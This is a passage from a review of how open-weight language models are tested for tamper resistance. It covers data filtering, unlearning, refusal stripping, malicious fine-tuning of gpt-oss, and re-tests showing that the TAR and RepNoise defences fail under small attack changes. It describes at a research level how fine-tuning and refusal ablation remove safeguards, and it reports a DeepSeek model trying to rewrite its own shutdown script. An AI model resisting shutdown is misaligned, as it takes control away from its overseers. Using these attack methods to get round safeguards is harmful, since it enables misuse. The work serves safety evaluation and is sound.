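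The filtered models could still use facts they had not learned if the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model. The claim that the filtered models "never learned" something therefore applies here to particular facts, not necessarily to the general ability to read and apply a scientific text.

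### Why a step count does not measure knowledge

The case for filtering rests partly on how slowly the filtered models learned. Rosati and colleagues dispute this reasoning by showing that rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing any of its outputs.

A model with two weights, u and v, that outputs their product is enough to see why. If g is the rate at which the error grows with the output, and η is a small learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes the output by approximately

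−ηg(u² + v²)

At u = 1 and v = 1 the output is 1 and the bracket equals 2. At u = 8 and v = 1/8 the output is still 1, but the bracket is slightly more than 64, so the same step moves the output about 32 times as far. Someone who counted fine-tuning steps might conclude that the second model had more hidden knowledge, although the two compute the same thing.

Language models contain products of this kind. A model multiplies two lists of numbers, called queries and keys, to decide how strongly one token should draw on another. Enlarging the weights that produce the queries and shrinking those that produce the keys by the same factor leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Rosati and colleagues did this to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, then fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates and tested them on 100 questions they had set aside. The table gives averages over three runs,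 except in the third column, which gives the median.

| Model | Rescaling | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | To learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | None | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | To learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

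Slow learning cannot show that a model lacks knowledge. The clearest evidence is the unfiltered model that was slowed by rescaling. It had been trained on the hazardous text and gave the same answers as before the rescaling, but it learned more slowly than the filtered model.

Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once scaling is taken into account. Their experiment is too small to establish this. It covers three runs of 293 updates on quiz questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps on scientific papers. The faster filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions but remained six points behind on the held-out ones, 54.0% against 60.0%. With 100 questions, that is a difference of six answers, which is too small to show convincingly whether a gap remains. The experiment also applied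 the faster scaling only to the filtered model. The unfiltered model might have sped up too, and an attacker would choose the fastest version of each. The held-out questions came from the full quiz, where choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so some of the gains may reflect test-taking skill.

Rosati and colleagues also trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles by topic, then used unlearning to suppress two of the topics. The unlearned model needed about 252 steps to recover them. A copy that had never had the news training needed only about 75 to learn the same topics, because pretraining had already prepared it for the task. That copy was much worse at the other topics, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is evidence against the idea that a model always relearns faster than it learns. In one run, rescaling cut the unlearned model's recovery from 280 steps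 to 25.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks trained on an artificial grammar. After fine-tuning had suppressed the grammar's lowest level of rules, the networks took longer to relearn them than to learn them from scratch, because the new training first had to undo the suppression.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that the amount of information a model holds about an answer need not determine how quickly it learns that answer. One of their constructions has a single weight, which is also the model's output. The weight starts at 0, takes one training step towards a secret answer of either +1 or −1, and then takes 50 steps towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, it ends at about +0.0005 or −0.0005. Its sign still gives the answer with certainty, so all the information remains, but relearning the answer takes practically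 as long as learning it for the first time. In another construction, the model multiplies its input by a weight of 0, and the right answer is always the input itself. The output reveals nothing about the answer, yet one training step can set the weight to 1 and make every answer correct.

### Making a subject harder to learn

If learning speed and knowledge are separate, a developer might be able to make a subject harder to learn, besides leaving it out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of all tokens, from the pretraining data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that lowered the probability the model assigned to a selection of the removed documents. They then measured how much fine-tuning on biomedical papers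 each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

At about 1 billion weights, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and one that had also gone through RMU after pretraining needed 0.15 million. The model with suppression during pretraining needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as filtering alone. At the smallest size, 113 million weights, suppression raised the number only threefold over filtering. Greater ignorance of medicine is unlikely to explain the extra resistance, since the suppressed model had trained on medical documents that the filtered one never saw, though in the opposite direction from normal training.

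A model's error before fine-tuning is also a poor guide to how well it will resist fine-tuning. In one version of the method, the ordinary and suppressing training steps shared the running averages that the training software uses to set the size of each update. This raised the smallest model's error on medical text far more than keeping the averages separate did, but nearly all of the extra error disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

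Every model in the study eventually matched the unfiltered one, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi used the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest against each model, which makes their comparison fairer than one with fixed settings, but rescaling the weights in some way might make the attack faster still. A model can also do well on their measure more easily than on a test of facts, because predicting biomedical papers depends partly on vocabulary and style. On medical questions, the suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one to the end of the attack.

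### What an evaluator may infer

Fast recovery during fine-tuning shows that the safeguard is easy to undo, but does not by itself show that unlearning left the knowledge in place. To conclude that the model already had the capability, an evaluator also needs to rule out that the fine-tuning taught it, either by testing on independent facts that the fine-tuning did not cover or by using training text that could not contain the answers. The evaluator can also fine-tune a comparison model that never saw the hazardous material. If that model gains the capability just as quickly, the speed probably comes from general ability.

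Slow recovery shows only that this attack needed this much training against these weights. Before treating the amount of training as a measure of resistance, the evaluator should try other learning rates and rescaled copies of the model, and report the fastest recovery. Even that result would not show whether the knowledge was hidden, removed or never learned.

If a fine-tuning attack recovers nothing, the knowledge may be gone, but the attack may also have used poor demonstrations, or the model may be too damaged to answer, as the TAR models nearly were. If the training data was thoroughly filtered, records of that data are better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than another failed attack would be. Even so, someone who already has the relevant papers could misuse the model to help apply them.

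## How should a model be tested before its weights are released?

Developers usually test the version of a model they plan to release, with its refusals in place. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this a key flaw, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it. One of their tests at OpenAI asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it for misuse, it scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

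An evaluator can remove a model's refusals to test the abilities it already has, or go further and train it to be as dangerous as a capable attacker could make it. Removing refusals is cheap enough to repeat on many models. The further training takes more money and skill, but it also covers abilities that an attacker could add.

### Stripping the refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, provide software for stripping refusals and measuring the result. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

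E = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it agrees to answer. E is accuracy multiplied by compliance, and the safety gap is E after the model's safeguards are stripped minus E before. For example, a model with 85% accuracy that complies with 5% of dangerous requests has an E of about 0.04. If stripping raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, E rises to about 0.81.

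In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from about 55% for a model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for one with 405 billion, and stripping hardly changed these scores. Stripping did raise compliance with dangerous requests, from typically less than 5% to up to 95%. With refusals in place, E stayed roughly level as the models grew, so tests of the released versions would have missed the growing risk.

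The product is a crude measure. A model that knew no biology and guessed every quiz answer would score 25%, so its E would be 0.25 if it complied with every request. The formula also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as the mostly harmless ones on the quiz.

Removing a model's refusals can also damage the model. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by fine-tuning, the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Refusal ablation, which edits the weights to remove a pattern of activations associated with refusing, had little effect on quality. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning might therefore underestimate what a model can do without its refusals.

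*TamperBench* handles this problem by limiting how much ability an attack may destroy. Its researchers ran nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for every pair. They then picked the most harmful result from the runs that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. The limit is relative, so a model that started at 50% could fall to 45% but not to 40%. An automated grader rated replies to harmful requests for compliance, detail and persuasiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74.

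Without the limit, the search would favour attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests but leave it incompetent. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, the MMLU-Pro score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may produce confident, detailed instructions that don't work, and a grader that rewards detail and persuasiveness may still score them highly.

The 10% limit is a judgement, and raising it to 20% produced higher harmfulness scores. An attack could also stay within the limit and still leave a model of little practical use if the model was already damaged. The TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended original.

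None of the 21 models had more than about 8 billion weights, but greater size does not seem to offer protection. In separate preliminary tests, harmful fine-tuning brought a model with 32 billion weights to a score of 0.86 and one with 70 billion to 0.93. These scores measure how helpful a model's replies to harmful requests appear, not whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

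Wallace and colleagues tried to answer that harder question before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could train an existing model much further but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. To raise its biology skills, they trained it to answer questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

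They compared the results with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three internal biology tests. On average, it performed about as well as o3 on four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite being trained for that skill.

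The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated computer networks, all the models failed every task unless they received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Repeated attempts could partly compensate for these weaknesses, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software, but it would be risky on a live system.

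OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and, according to OpenAI, concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring the model to High. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The study may not have found the model's worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped more. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how far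 below High a model with o3's scores would be.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined one. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others could develop further.

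### What a release adds

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It wanted to estimate the marginal risk of the release, meaning the danger it would add to what attackers could already download. If W is a model's capability after the strongest realistic tampering, the quantity of interest is

marginal capability = W(new model) − highest W among existing open models

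Wallace and colleagues estimated W for gpt-oss but did not fine-tune the rival models. They used jailbreaks to bypass the rivals' refusals on the long-answer biology test, and in some comparisons they included a browsing product apparently based on DeepSeek R1. They acknowledge that these scores understate the rivals' worst case.

The study did not fine-tune the rival models, so gpt-oss probably looks like a larger addition to the existing risk than it was. Fine-tuning would most likely have raised the rivals' scores and narrowed the difference. The conclusion that the marginal risk was small therefore still holds, although the danger of the existing models remains uncertain. When the team compared gpt-oss without fine-tuning or browsing with the unmodified rivals, another open model scored at or near its level on most biology tests. The exception was a new test about faults in real laboratory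 procedures, where gpt-oss, with or without malicious fine-tuning, outscored every rival.

Benchmark scores also leave out reasons an attacker might prefer one model to another, such as how easy it is to run or fine-tune. And small marginal risks can add up across releases. If ten successive releases each raised the best available score by three points, each increase would look small, but together they would raise it by 30. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and recommend that developers consider absolute risk too.

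An absolute test checks whether the tampered model crosses a fixed danger level, regardless of what other models are available. It can stop a gradual rise in danger across releases, but it may also block a model that adds almost nothing to the existing danger. A marginal test, which measures how much danger a model adds to what is already available, would allow that model even if both it and its rivals were dangerous. It makes sense for developers to use both tests, the absolute one to decide when to be concerned and the marginal one to estimate how much harm they could prevent by withholding the model.

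### Small changes that defeat a safeguard

A model can seem resistant because the tester did not try hard enough. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated published tests of the defences RepNoise and TAR, using only the kinds of attack that each defence's developers had considered. They first ran each attack five times, changing only the order of the training examples.

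Both defences, TAR and RepNoise, failed in repeated tests. In the original TAR tests, accuracy on WMDP-Bio stayed near guessing after two fine-tuning attacks and reached about 45% after a third. In the repeated tests, the highest accuracy across five runs exceeded 60% for each of the three attacks, close to the accuracy of the unprotected model. RepNoise failed in some runs, with harmfulness scores almost as high as those of a model without the defence.

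Small changes also made the attacks more reliable, such as replacing the original training software with a widely used program or starting training more gently. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first few updates so large that they damaged the model, so an attacker who began slowly could avoid much of its effect. Scores also depended on how the testers read the answers. An early TAR model appeared to be guessing when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but it got more than 45% right when they used its normal chat format and read its full replies.

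An average over many attacks can hide the ones that succeed. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported an average over 28 attacks, but 20 of these fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst result is more informative than the average.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to particular attacks, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15-rated safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating does not cover other tools or longer attempts. *TamperBench* shows how this could apply to models. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack with few harmful examples. Against full-strength fine-tuning, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. Booster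 might help protect against accidental damage during ordinary fine-tuning, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

### If every safeguard can fail

Since enough training can undo any safeguard, evaluators should report the capability that the tampered model reached and the resources used to reach it, not just that the safeguard failed. Further training removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, yet OpenAI judged that the model remained below its High capability threshold. A model with little dangerous ability can therefore pass a test based on a fixed capability threshold without having any durable safeguard.

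The difficulty of tampering matters more when the tampered model does become dangerous. A safeguard can still help if it makes tampering harder than the attacker's other options, such as using a different open model. *TamperTest*, a framework presented in 2026, measures safety and general ability throughout a fine-tuning run instead of only before and after it, and summarises the results in a single number, the tamper resistance integral. A full curve of capability against the resources used for tampering would be more useful still, because it would show developers what attackers with different budgets could achieve.

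Fine-tuning attacks may cost too little to deter many people. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also found that when other researchers attacked defences whose developers had reported resistance to thousands of steps or more, the defences withstood several hundred at best. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models cost about $200. The attacker in the gpt-oss study, with at least $1 million, could afford 5,000 such runs.

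These estimates are for fairly small models. According to the essay, nobody has rigorously studied how the resources needed to overcome different safeguards change with model size. Attackers also need more than computing power. Suitable training data may be harder to get, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is a serious obstacle. Since step counts can mislead, an estimate of the resources an attack requires should cover money, data, expertise and time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that misuse evaluations have neglected detailed profiles of likely attackers. Such profiles would make these resource budgets easier to set.

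### What developers do and what the rules ask

Few developers have published tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six families' documentation mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only gpt-oss's reported tampering tests. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Other developers may have run tests without publishing them. Dombrowski and colleagues note that Meta, for example, said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not report its methods or results.

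Developers published more about their release decisions in 2026. After releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It describes the company's policy of testing safety robustly, releasing models in stages, and choosing "the most open option the evidence supports".

DeepSeek, whose R1 model had come without published safety evaluations, issued a risk policy on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will now approve online access and the release of weights separately. About a week earlier, the outside evaluator Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters active. Separate approval makes sense because people who download the weights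 can run the model without those filters.

DeepSeek will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. This marginal comparison alone would permit the gradual climb that Wallace and colleagues warn about. The policy also cites red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These could set an absolute limit if DeepSeek applies them to tampered versions of its models.

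Official guidance has begun to address tampering. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models for safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. It also asks evaluators to match the effort that likely misusers could make. Qi and colleagues cite 2024 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as an early suggestion that durable safeguards could help manage the risks of open-weight models. But asking for durable safeguards is not enough without a demanding test, since RepNoise and TAR both looked durable in their developers' experiments and less durable in those of Qi and colleagues.

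*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a research proposal from November 2026, treats worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It also recommends that developers consider other changes users might make, including pruning the model, merging it with another, and training a new model on its outputs. The gpt-oss study is the most thorough published example, but it relied mainly on reinforcement learning and so covers only part of that list.
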